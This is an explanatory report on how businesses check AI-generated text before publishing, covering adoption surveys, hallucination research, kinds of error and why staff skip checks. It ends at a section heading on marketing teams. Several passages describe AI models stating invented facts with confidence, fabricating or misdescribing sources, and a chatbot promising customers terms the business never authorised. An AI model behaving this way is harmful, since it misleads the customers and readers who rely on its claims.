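# How businesses check AI-generated content before publishing it

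## What does it mean to check AI-generated content?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images and other material on request. Businesses use it to write advertisements, web pages, reports, legal documents and replies to customers. Checking this content means comparing it with something outside it, such as a source, a company policy or the checker's own knowledge of the subject, and correcting whatever is wrong, if possible before anyone outside the business relies on it.

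Much of this work falls to non-expert businesses, which are organisations that use AI tools, usually bought ready-made, but have no staff who build or evaluate AI systems. Such a business may still be expert in its own trade. Law firms, hotels and builders' merchants can all be non-expert businesses in this sense.

### Who uses AI, and for what

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), conducted for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 private-sector businesses with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. About 16% were using AI, and 85% of those used it to process or generate text, the category that includes ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Among the text users, 71% had bought a ready-made product and 14% had built or adapted one themselves. One very small retailer said, "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create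 our own." Three-quarters of the text users had either started within the past year or were still running a pilot.

DSIT also asked 919 businesses that used AI, or planned to, what it was for. Creative work and content creation was the most common answer, at 77%. When asked which parts of the business were involved, 72% named marketing, 46% customer service and 16% legal work. These percentages include planned use, so they overstate what businesses were producing with AI in early 2025.

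According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, the share was 28%. Language models, the technology behind text-writing tools, were the most common type, used by 18% of businesses with ten or more employees. Figures from other surveys are much higher. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives in which 71% of UK firms reported using AI. It attributes part of the gap to the question asked, because executives are more likely to say yes when asked whether their firm uses AI anywhere at all.

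Employees are adopting AI faster than their employers. ONS found that 55% of working people used AI for work or education, and suggests that some take up the tools on their own initiative. DSIT's interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, so they would have missed that kind of use. A business that doesn't know its employees are using AI can't arrange to check the text they generate with it.

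### Why a fluent sentence can be false

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by repeating this prediction. Looking up facts is a separate step, which many products now add through web search. A hallucination is something a model states as fact that is invented or that no source supports.

The usual explanation for models' false statements is that training rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student facing a hard exam. Suppose a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions where a model has a one-in-five chance of being right, guessing every time earns about 20 marks and produces about 80 false statements. Answering "I don't know" every time earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues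 argue that guessing persists even in the best systems because developers tune their models to do well on tests marked this way.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. This training rewards models for sounding confident whether or not their facts are right. Because an AI draft's confident tone comes partly from this training, it doesn't show that the draft is accurate.

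Whether hallucination can be eliminated is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof does not establish how often errors occur in ordinary use. The paper also cites evidence that models have internal signals of their own uncertainty, which developers can use to reduce the error rate.

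OpenAI has reduced how often ChatGPT makes major false claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives the share of real ChatGPT replies that contained at least one such claim while the model could search the web. The share was 20.6% for GPT-4o, 11.6% for its successor, the main GPT-5 model, and 4.8% for the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models.

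A useful measure for late 2026 is *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall across business, law, health and other fields, launched in October by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those that drew a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission of ignorance. The lowest rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both from Google, and 14% for Command A+. Carbon's published scores work out to roughly 59 right answers in every 100 questions, 5 wrong ones, and 36 that it declined or answered in part. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, at 68%. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could already answer, so these figures don't predict the error rate in simpler content, such as a holiday brochure.

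Even with web search, models still make many errors when the subject is obscure. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked leading models deliberately difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and required a citation for each factual claim. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Newer models have since overtaken it.

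Even if an AI model makes only a few errors per hundred answers, a business that publishes hundreds of pages will publish some of them. Some experienced users think such errors are largely a thing of the past. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November essay on Anthropic's newest model, writes that the remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", but this is one expert's experience with the strongest model on the market. A small business may well be using something weaker, since ONS found that free software was the most common way for businesses in retail, hospitality and manufacturing to get AI.

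### Kinds of error

The errors that matter to a business require different kinds of checks. A fabricated source is a case, study, quotation or reference that does not exist, such as the invented judgments that some lawyers have filed in court. This is the easiest error to catch if someone looks for the source, because they will not find it.

A misdescribed source exists but does not contain what the text attributes to it. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that wrote that SimpleQA, a well-known set of test questions for AI, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper is real and the model cited it correctly, but SimpleQA's designers required questions whose answers do not change over time. A checker who confirmed only that the paper exists would have approved the sentence.

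AI-generated content can also include claims that are wrong or out of date. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked AI tools about travellers' rights, Copilot wrongly answered that a cancelled or delayed flight always entitles the passenger to a full refund. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the replies to 22 of them. Many were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and several models gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A Glasgow letting agent could therefore publish real English rules that do not apply in Scotland. Fan and colleagues do not count errors from stale training data as hallucination, and a business that checks only for invented claims will miss them.

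The last kind of error is a promise that the business never authorised. For example, a shop might accept returns for 30 days while its chatbot tells a customer 90. A checker has to consult the shop's own terms to catch this error, because outside reference works don't cover them. The business may still be liable for the chatbot's promise. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a chatbot's reply of this kind.

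### Drafts and live answers

How a business can check AI-generated text depends on whether anyone can read it before it goes out. A draft is text that a person can read before release, such as a blog post, a court filing or a product description. A live answer is a chatbot reply that goes straight to the customer.

The same software can produce both drafts and live content. An employee who asks ChatGPT for a reply to a complaint and reads it before sending it is working from a draft. If the business puts a similar model on its website to answer complaints directly, every reply is live. DSIT's figure of 46% for customer service does not separate the two.

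When a chatbot answers questions live, checking has to happen before and after the reply. The business can test questions before launch, limit the documents the chatbot draws on, and read transcripts afterwards. Testing gives less assurance than checking a printed leaflet, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

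A business can check a draft before publishing it, but it may not do so. If a shop generates 500 product descriptions and uploads them without reading them, its customers get text that no one has checked, just as they would with an AI answer generated live.

### Kinds of check, and how to measure them

In a read-through, a person reads the text and corrects what looks wrong, without opening any sources. A source check takes much more effort because it involves comparing each factual claim, quotation or citation with the original. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and verify just over 120 claims from ten AI answers about research. The job took about ten hours because the students had to understand the cited papers before they could judge the claims, and they still disagreed on about 7% of the judgments.

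A spot check covers a sample of outputs instead of all of them. The term refers to how many outputs someone checks, not how closely. A business that spot-checks one newsletter in five can simply read it through or trace every claim in it to its source.

Two numbers describe how well any such arrangement works. Review coverage is the share of AI outputs that anyone checks before use. Detection rate is the share of the errors present in the checked output that the check finds. Suppose a shop generates 200 product descriptions containing 40 errors, and an employee reads 50 of them, picked at random. Coverage is 25%. Those 50 will contain about 10 errors, and if the employee finds 6, the detection rate is 60%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all errors caught:

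25% × 60% = 15%

So the shop corrects 6 errors and the other 34 reach customers. If it caught 90% of the errors in the same 50 descriptions, 31 would still reach customers. Reading all 200 at the original 60% detection rate would reduce that to 16. In this example, checking more descriptions prevents more errors than checking each one more thoroughly, although the shop could improve on a random sample by choosing the descriptions that contain statistics or guarantees.

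A business can calculate its coverage from its own records. Its detection rate is harder to know because it has no record of the errors it missed. To estimate that rate, someone has to plant known errors in the text or check the same text again more carefully. A manager who reports that staff "always check" AI output has given neither the coverage nor the detection rate.

### A product paragraph, checked two ways

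Suppose a small company called Tarnside sells water bottles, and its owner asks a chatbot for a paragraph for the website. The company, the people and the survey here are all invented. The chatbot produces this:

> Seven in ten office workers drink too little water during the day, according to a 2024 survey by the Deskwell Institute. "A bottle on the desk is the easiest habit to keep," says nutritionist Orla Penhale. Every Tarnside bottle comes with a lifetime guarantee against leaks.

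All three sentences are wrong. The Deskwell Institute did run a survey, but seven in ten workers actually said they would like to drink more water. Penhale is a real nutritionist but never said the words attributed to them. Tarnside guarantees its bottles for two years.

On a read-through, the owner would notice a misspelt product name, a clumsy phrase, or a figure as odd as 170%, but the paragraph has none of these. The owner will probably miss both the statistic, which is plausible, and the quotation, which sounds like something a nutritionist might say. The owner knows the company's terms, so may question the word "lifetime" in the guarantee, but a freelance copywriter would have no reason to. If the owner catches only the guarantee, the read-through has a detection rate of one in three.

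A source check starts with the survey. The owner has to open it and find the question that the workers answered. A quick search shows that the Deskwell Institute exists and published a survey in 2024, and a hurried checker might stop there. Fan and colleagues describe the same weakness in an earlier automated fact-checker, which read only the snippets that a search engine returned and could accept a false claim because an ambiguous snippet seemed to support it.

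The owner can check the quotation by searching for its exact words. If the search finds no match, Penhale may still have said them, perhaps in an interview that is not online. But the owner would have no grounds for printing them, and would have to ask Penhale or cut the sentence.

Checking the guarantee against Tarnside's terms of sale takes a minute, provided someone recognizes it as a claim that needs checking. If a chatbot on Tarnside's website had made the same promise in a live answer, the customer would have read it before the owner did.

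## How many businesses check AI output before using it?

Most businesses that use AI say they check at least some of what it produces, but only about a quarter say they check all of it. Published estimates range from 27% to 99%, mainly because researchers asked different people different questions. All the estimates rely on what people say about themselves or their employer. None of the researchers watched staff at work or compared the answers with company records.

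Four large surveys cover many industries. DSIT asked the 700 businesses in its UK telephone survey that were using AI how much human oversight they applied to it. *The state of AI*, by the management consultancy McKinsey, reports the share of AI-generated content that employees review before use. Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, surveys small and medium-sized firms every month, and *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) summarises three months of their answers about safeguards. Melbourne Business School and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed employees, and the school's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports the share who had ever used AI output without evaluating it.

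| Survey | Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | February to May 2025 | The person responsible for technology at 700 UK businesses using AI | How much human input or checking the business applies to AI outputs or decisions | Significant 67%, some 17%, a little 10%, none 2% |
| McKinsey | July 2024 | People whose organisations use generative AI, from a sample of 1,491 in 101 countries | How much AI-generated content employees review before use | All of it: 27%. One-fifth of it or less: a similar share |
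| Saadeldin | December 2025 to February 2026 | Owners and decision-makers at Australian firms with up to 500 employees, at least 400 firms a month | Which of ten practices the firm has in place | About half of AI users check results before they affect customers |
| Melbourne Business School | November 2024 to January 2025 | Employees, from a sample of over 48,000 people in 47 countries | Whether they have used AI output at work without evaluating it | 66% have |

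### Some of the output, or all of it

In its summary, DSIT says that 84% of businesses do at least some checking. That figure combines the 67% that reported significant checking and the 17% that reported some. It leaves out the 10% that reported a little, which would bring the total to 94%. Of the rest, 2% reported none, 1% said it varied and 3% did not know.

These categories describe effort, not how much of the output gets checked. One owner might call reading every tenth document closely "significant" checking, and another might say the same of glancing at all of them. DSIT's report prints the wrong question beneath the chart, so readers can't see the wording interviewers used. The categories also combine checking with "input", so some businesses may have counted the time their staff spend rewriting drafts. The answers cover every kind of AI a business uses, including non-text tools such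 as image recognition.

McKinsey came closer to measuring coverage by asking what share of the content employees review. If the "similar share" at the bottom of the scale is also 27%, the remaining 46% of respondents either fell in between or did not know. Assuming they all fell in between, average coverage could range from about 36% (if the bottom group reviewed nothing and the middle group just over a fifth) to about 78% (if the bottom group reviewed a full fifth and the middle group almost everything). This average gives an organisation that publishes ten AI-written pages a year the same weight as one that publishes ten thousand.

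The results from DSIT and McKinsey are compatible. For example, a shop owner might read every AI-written newsletter but upload AI-written product descriptions unread. That owner could honestly report "some" or even "significant" checking to DSIT, but could not tell McKinsey that staff review everything.

Chatbots make complete review even harder. McKinsey's examples of review before use include an employee checking a chatbot's response before the customer sees it. No employee does this when a chatbot answers live, so a business with an ordinary website chatbot can't truthfully say it reviews all its AI output, even if its staff read their drafts carefully.

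Polls commissioned by companies with something to sell show how much a question's wording can affect the result. The research firm Censuswide surveyed 1,000 UK decision-makers for UnlikelyAI, which markets its own AI as more reliable than ordinary language models. According to TechRound, 99% said they check AI outputs and 87% said they trust them, though Quinn's *AI Burnout Costing UK Firms £29 Billion A Year* reports the claim as being that their staff regularly check. According to Brightmine's *AI mistrust costing businesses £29bn*, checking ranged from a quick "sense check" to redoing some or all of the task by hand. With a definition that broad, it is unsurprising that almost everyone said yes.

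Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs, asked over 1,000 employed Americans how often they review AI output before using it. In its *AI Oversight Gap Report*, 35% said rarely or only occasionally. Someone who reviews AI output occasionally does still check it, so the same person could be among both the 99% in the other poll and the 35% in this one.

### Ever, usually or always

Melbourne Business School reports that 66% of employees "have used AI output in their work without evaluating it". This figure doesn't distinguish employees who did this once from those who do it every day.

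The survey's result reveals little about how often employees check AI output. Suppose an employee uses AI once each working day and checks 99% of the outputs, with the lapses falling at random. The chance of getting through 107 uses without a lapse is 0.99^107, or about 34%, so after roughly five months this employee has a 66% chance of having used something unchecked. The survey's result could therefore come from a workforce made up entirely of such people or from one in which two-thirds of people never check anything.

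News reports have treated the figure as a measure of habit. Desmarais (2025), in the Euronews article *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it*, wrote that most employees "admit they don't fact-check its results before using it at work". Melbourne Business School's own press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), similarly changed "have used" to "rely on". The survey is good evidence that most employees don't check every output, because about two-thirds admitted to at least one lapse, but it can't show how many outputs go unchecked.

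One problem with asking people what they "always" do is that few can vouch for every occasion. The answers also vary widely between small polls. Salivio (2026), in *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds*, reports that 27% of 75 senior marketing leaders always review AI output, whereas in NP Digital's *Does Human Review Actually Fix AI Content Inaccuracies?* (2026), most of 100 companies said they always do.

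### Managers and employees

The large surveys differ most when managers and employees in the same country describe checking. In DSIT's survey, 2% of UK businesses using AI said they did no checking. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 58% of UK employees had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, according to Bailiwick Express' *An untameable beast study reveals growing concerns among AI users*.

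Part of this gap comes from the questions. DSIT's respondents described what their business generally does, and a business with a sound routine can still employ people who sometimes skip it. Managers also don't know about all the AI use in their business. Melbourne Business School found that 57% of employees hide their use of AI and present AI-generated work as their own. About 70% of those using AI at work use free public tools, while 42% use tools their employer provides. A manager who believes an employee wrote a report has no reason to ask whether anyone checked the AI's claims in it. DSIT's interviews suggest that even when managers know about the AI, checking is usually up to whoever used the tool, so the person answering the survey may be guessing.

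Employees' answers also cast doubt on claims that a business reviews everything. If 58% of UK employees have used AI output without checking it, 42% have not. In a business where three employees use AI, assuming their habits are unrelated, the chance that all three have always checked is 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 7%. The true figure is probably higher because colleagues share rules and managers, but the chance still falls as more people in the business use AI.

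Employees' answers are imperfect evidence too. Some may have been thinking of trivial uses, such as asking for a synonym, where there was little to evaluate. The answers also cover both internal work and material for customers, and an unchecked meeting summary matters less than an unchecked price list. The 58% therefore can't be read as the share of UK employees who send unchecked text to the public.

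### Plans, confidence and the respectable answer

The Australian figure of about half is lower than DSIT's 84%, but the survey's wording creates different problems. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* lists the option firms could select as "We/We will check AI results before they affect customers/clients", which covers both present practice and future plans. The survey also puts the question to firms that only intend to adopt AI within the next year. Saadeldin excludes those firms by reporting the result for current users alone, but a current user could still select the option for a check it has yet to introduce.

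Other features of the question could make the result too low. The list has a separate option for regularly reviewing AI outputs for accuracy, and a business that reads its drafts might select only that one. A firm that uses AI only for internal work, such as sorting its own sales data, has no customer-facing results to check. The true share could therefore be above or below half. Checking before customers are affected was still the most common safeguard among current users, well ahead of telling customers about AI or giving them a way to raise concerns.

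The research company Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people responsible for developing or deploying AI in their organisations for its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). About 58% were highly confident in their mechanisms for human control, but only 23% had implemented specific oversight and control measures. Testing and monitoring showed a similar gap, of 33 percentage points. The Index covers AI systems of every kind, so 23% is not an estimate of how many organisations check AI-written text. But the results suggest that organisations give more favourable answers to general questions about oversight, such as DSIT's, than to questions about particular measures.

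Nearly 250 organisations later completed an online version of the Index and showed less overconfidence. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that they rated their own ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average. Their measured score was 44 out of 100, which Fifth Quadrant considers close to their own rating. These organisations chose to assess themselves, so they may have been more willing than most to admit weaknesses. Only 20% had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences and new risks once a system was in use, and 17% had oversight suited to systems that learn or act on their own.

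Survey respondents also tend to give answers that reflect well on them, which researchers call social desirability bias. Few managers would want to tell a government interviewer that nobody checks what their business publishes, so the share of businesses that report checking is probably inflated, though none of these surveys measured by how much. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, the true share of employees who have used AI output without evaluating it may be higher than 66%, because doing so is embarrassing to admit.

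### Size and sector

The surveys give little evidence that large companies check AI output more than small ones, even though large companies have compliance departments and more to lose. DSIT found at least some checking at 87% of large businesses, 77% of mid-sized businesses and 87% of micro businesses, which had five to nine employees and were the smallest in its sample. A ten-point gap between subgroups of a 700-business sample is modest evidence of a difference, but the figures don't show checking rising steadily with size.

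Micro businesses may score well partly because the person who answers the survey is closer to the work. The owner of a six-person firm who takes the call may well generate and read the text themselves, while the head of technology at a firm of 150 has to answer on behalf of the marketing department. DSIT found that on average 38% of staff at micro businesses use AI, compared with 18% at medium-sized ones.

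Larger organisations have more formal measures. In the Fifth Quadrant Index, organisations with at least 1,000 employees averaged 47 out of 100, compared with 40 for those with 20 to 99 employees. At the end of 2024, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries. Its report, *Generative AI and the SME workforce*, found that a third or fewer of those using generative AI were taking measures such as training staff or setting internal guidelines. But formal measures don't show whether a firm checks its output, because small firms can check without a written policy and staff at large firms can ignore one. McKinsey found that respondents at larger organisations were much more likely than others to report managing cybersecurity and privacy risks, but no more likely to report addressing inaccuracy.

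Checking varies more clearly by sector. McKinsey's respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than those in other industries to say that employees review all AI output. DSIT found at least some checking at 91% of firms in business services and administration, against 84% overall. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so their agreement is some evidence that the difference is real. These firms probably check more because many of them sell documents and advice under their own name and already reviewed junior colleagues' work before AI arrived.

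DSIT's report gives no separate figures on checking for shops, hotels or builders. This is a significant gap because many non-expert businesses are in these sectors. DSIT found that 91% of hotel and catering businesses using or planning to use AI wanted it for creative work and content, compared with 77% overall, so they have a lot of text to check.

### More recent evidence

McKinsey's figure of 27% is now more than two years old. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, does not report how much AI output employees review. The closest item is whether an organisation has "determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop", meaning when a person must validate them. Practices of this kind were more common among the 92 respondents whose organisations benefited most from AI. But a business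 could answer yes even if it had decided that its product descriptions need no human reader and published all of them unread.

It is hard to say whether checking has become more or less common since 2024. Experience and publicised mistakes may have made some businesses more careful, but better models may have made others less careful, since people have less reason to check a tool that seldom seems wrong. Companies are also making more use of AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own. If an agent drafts and sends a message in one operation, there is no obvious point at which someone would read it first. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were using agents beyond the pilot stage, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

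The Australian tracker is the most recent large survey to ask businesses directly about checking, but it does not measure coverage. The Resume Now poll is slightly newer, since CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reported on it in April, but it comes from a company with a commercial interest in AI and surveyed American workers of all kinds.

### What range the figures support

The evidence best supports a modest claim, that a large majority of businesses using AI check some of its output. In DSIT's UK figures, the share is between 84% and 94%, depending on whether checking "a little" counts. Some businesses may say they check because it sounds responsible, but this would have to be very common for the true share to be below half.

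A reasonable estimate is that half to two-thirds of businesses routinely check AI output. The lower figure is the share of Australian firms that check results before they affect customers, and the upper is the share of UK businesses that reported significant checking. This range is less certain because the two groups were asked different questions, and neither question measured how many outputs a business checks.

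Probably no more than about a quarter of businesses check all their AI output before using it. McKinsey's 27% is the only direct estimate from a large cross-sector survey, and employees' own accounts suggest that some of the managers and staff who said their organisation checks everything were mistaken. The figure may also not reflect small firms, since 42% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is most reasonable to assume that someone at a typical small business looks at some of the AI output and that some of it reaches customers unread.

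## How do people check, and why do they skip it?

In most businesses that use AI, the person who asked for the text reads it and decides whether it is good enough. DSIT followed up its survey with 100 interviews in spring 2025, and most of the AI users interviewed said someone always reviewed the output. Only a few had a set procedure, usually a checklist.

A small construction firm said that after giving the AI an instruction, "you review that data and publish it". A very small firm that uses ChatGPT for its blog expects whoever generates a post to know the subject, so that they can confirm while proofreading that the text is "relevant". Both checks sound like read-throughs, and neither firm mentions opening a source, even though a relevant post can still contain an invented statistic.

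### Who does the checking

When a business leaves checking to each employee, how reliable the text is depends on that employee's habits. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a questionnaire whose measures include how inclined people are to verify AI output. People with higher scores checked more often, used a wider variety of methods and fact-checked more accurately.

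Few of the businesses that DSIT interviewed had a policy on using AI responsibly, and most had no plans to write one. Without clear rules, some employees keep quiet about using AI, which makes it harder to ask a colleague for help. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 19 professional and office workers, four of them at organisations with 10 to 50 employees. A cybersecurity engineer whose employer's AI policy was still in draft preferred not to mention using AI, and suspected that everyone else was doing the same. But an HR officer at a small agricultural institution went over AI-assisted work with a supervisor, and an accountant confirmed AI answers with senior colleagues.

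The most thorough checking routine in these studies comes from a Kenyan law firm. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The interviews date from 2023, when the tools were much weaker, but they give unusual detail about what happens to an AI draft before it reaches a client. At the law firm, verifying sources is partly the job of a librarian, who checks with the official gazette and the government printer whether Parliament has changed the legislation. The partner tells staff to treat AI as a starting point and go back to the statutes.

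Most small businesses don't employ a librarian, but they may be able to find other people to check AI-generated content. In *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026) brought entrepreneurs together to check AI-generated business plans, in which a wrong price or an invented product could lose someone a loan. The software linked each claim in a plan to what the entrepreneur had entered. Participants asked for printed copies and drew on one another's knowledge to verify claims they couldn't easily judge alone. The work is at an early stage, but it suggests that local business groups could organise this kind of checking.

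### What people do when they check

The largest collection of answers in people's own words comes from a survey of the general public. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,503 US adults in May 2025 whether, why and how they check AI results. Of the 890 who gave valid answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they check rarely or not at all. About 25% mentioned comparing the result with other sources, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious.

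Respondents typed their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so the figures for particular methods are probably too low. Someone who regularly looks things up but wrote only "yes" would not be counted in the 25%. The 75% is also hard to interpret, because "yes" could mean anything from a glance to a full source check.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks. In written answers, 114 people (36%) described comparing AI output with outside sources, such as official manuals or websites. Only 23 (7%) described opening the sources the AI had cited. This may be partly because many AI drafts cite no sources. When a draft does cite one, opening it is the most direct way to find out whether it supports what the draft says.

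Some people check one AI tool against another. A financial consultant in Nigeria told Abdulhamid and colleagues about giving the same prompt to three tools. If the answers contradict one another, at least one is wrong and the user knows to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the tools may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Asking the same tool again may not show which answer is right. One legal professional who challenged an answer received "a different version" and wondered which to believe.

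Much of what people call reviewing is editing for style. A marketing coordinator told Xia and colleagues about rereading ChatGPT's text to "put my own personal stamp on it", and a lecturer removes words such as "delves" that people associate with AI. Rewriting may lead someone to notice an error, but it can also leave a fabricated quotation in place while removing the clichés that might have prompted the next reader to look harder.

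Other workers avoid the problem by not asking AI for facts. The head of a Kenyan creative writing business uses Google for research, and another worker takes statistics from industry websites. Both still draft with AI, but they have fewer AI-generated claims to verify.

### Reasons for skipping a check

Lee and colleagues also looked at what kept people from thinking critically when they used AI. In their study, critical thinking includes setting goals and refining prompts as well as checking, but these reasons apply to checking too:

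| Reason | People who gave it, out of 319 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI or reliance on it | 83 | Making a passage sound professional, which the user "knew" ChatGPT could do |
| Difficulty judging the answer | 58 | Translation or mathematics that the user doesn't understand |
| The task seems trivial | 55 | A social media post or a summary of meeting minutes |
| Lack of time | 44 | A sales representative with a daily quota |
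| The output is secondary to the task | 14 | An image used only as a visual reference |
| Checking is someone else's job | 11 | Marketing copy that another part of the team verifies |

People often trust AI more as they use it. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked AI results at first and later felt less need to. This is reasonable if their early checks were good. An employee learns much more about the tool by comparing 50 answers with their sources and finding no errors than by reading 50 fluent answers. Other respondents trusted AI for poor reasons, such as its access to the whole internet.

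Skipping a check makes sense when little depends on the result, as with a list of possible newsletter names. But a task can feel trivial because it is quick, even when customers will rely on the text. Social media posts, one of the examples in the table, are usually public. A large business told DSIT that it used ChatGPT mainly for time-saving tasks and said, "There is no oversight required." In the same interviews, however, a very small retailer said that AI often made mistakes in emails and articles, which caused problems with refunds and false information in advertising.

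Others feel that checking defeats the purpose of using AI. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents wrote. Checking can take up all the time saved if the text contains enough claims. The Nigerian consultant estimated that AI saved at least 80 minutes on a two-hour job, reducing it to 40 minutes at most. The students in the *HalluHard* study took roughly five minutes per claim to verify difficult statements about research. At that rate, checking 16 claims would take 80 minutes. Most business claims are easier to check, so a paragraph with three of them would take 15 minutes at most.

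Leaving the check to someone else can work well if that person knows to do it. The marketing writer in the table had a team that verified and rewrote the copy. A smaller business may have no such team, or the writer and the manager may each assume the other has checked.

Lack of knowledge is harder to overcome, because people may turn to AI when they don't know a subject. A partner in a Nigerian supplies business used AI to contribute to a joint proposal in a field where they had "no deep experience or understanding". The partner considered the result a success, but had little basis for judging whether the content was correct. A trainer in the power industry warned Abdulhamid and colleagues that people can't review text outside their expertise.

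People can be willing to check AI output and still find it hard to judge. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of the university students surveyed endorsed verification, but fewer reported getting better at judging whether output was accurate. A shop owner without legal training can find out whether a cited regulation exists, but may not be able to tell whether it applies to their shop.

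### Confidence in AI and in oneself

People who are more confident in AI report thinking less critically about what it produces. For each task, Lee and colleagues asked participants for separate ratings, from one to five, of their confidence in AI's ability to do the task, their own ability to do it without AI, and their ability to evaluate the output. The researchers then compared these ratings with whether participants reported any critical thinking, which they did in 59% of the examples.

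With other factors held constant, each extra point of confidence in AI was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking. If the chance was 50% at one level of confidence, it would be about 33% one point higher and 20% two points higher. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in one's own ability, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output.

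The study found no such link for general trust in AI. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, conclude from these results that the effect of confidence depends on what the person is confident about. An estate agent might question an AI summary of the local housing market but accept a paragraph on property tax from the same tool, even though the tax paragraph is the one that more needs checking against a source.

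In 55% of the examples where people rated the effort of evaluation, they said it took less effort with AI than without, and in 16% they said it took more. The more confident they were in AI, the less effort they reported. The ratings can't show whether AI made evaluation easier or people did less of it.

The results don't establish that confidence causes people to check less. People may be most confident in AI on tasks it does well, where less scrutiny is justified. The participants also described their own behaviour, after reading examples of critical thinking that may have encouraged them to report more of it. About 72% were under 35, so the results may not apply to older business owners.

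### Checking only what looks wrong

Checking only when something looks suspicious saves time and catches errors that contradict what the reader knows, such as a wrong returns period. But Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit may lead people to skip verification when the output contains only hard-to-spot errors.

Fabricated sources are often errors of this kind. Because the model predicts likely words, an invented court case tends to have plausible names, a real court and a believable date. Readers judge whether a citation looks right by comparing it with others they have seen, and the invented one fits the pattern. A sales manager in Kenya told Abdulhamid and colleagues that AI answers could seem correct while their cited links led to error pages. Readers would have to click the links to discover this.

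People may be even less likely to question AI output when it looks polished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something such as a document, code or an interactive tool, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. The data cover users' actual behavior rather than their recollections, but leave out any checks they made outside the chat. Some of the items may also have been designs or code, for which factual accuracy mattered less.

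Checking only the answers that look wrong can also make people overestimate the tool. Suppose an employee receives 100 AI answers and 10 are wrong, but only 2 of those look odd. The employee corrects those 2 and concludes that the AI is right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. The other 8 errors go out to customers, and unless someone complains, the employee assumes they were correct. The employee then has less reason to check the next answer.

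Some workers in Abdulhamid and colleagues' study decide what to check based on the kind of claim rather than whether it looks right. One sales manager looks for references to support AI output even when it seems "quite correct", because they may have to defend it. Someone following this kind of rule would open the source for every statistic or quotation.

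## How do marketing teams and consultancies check what they publish?

Marketing teams and consultancies publish a lot of text under their employer's name, and many now draft it with AI. The evidence about marketing teams comes mainly from surveys in which marketers describe their own habits, while the evidence about consultancies comes from published reports in which outsiders found errors. Consultancies wrote many of those reports to attract clients, so the two fields overlap.

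The large consultancies employ AI specialists and sell advice about AI, so they do not count as non-expert businesses. Their cases are still useful because investigators have checked the references one by one and published the results, which rarely happens with small firms' brochures.

### How often marketers review AI text

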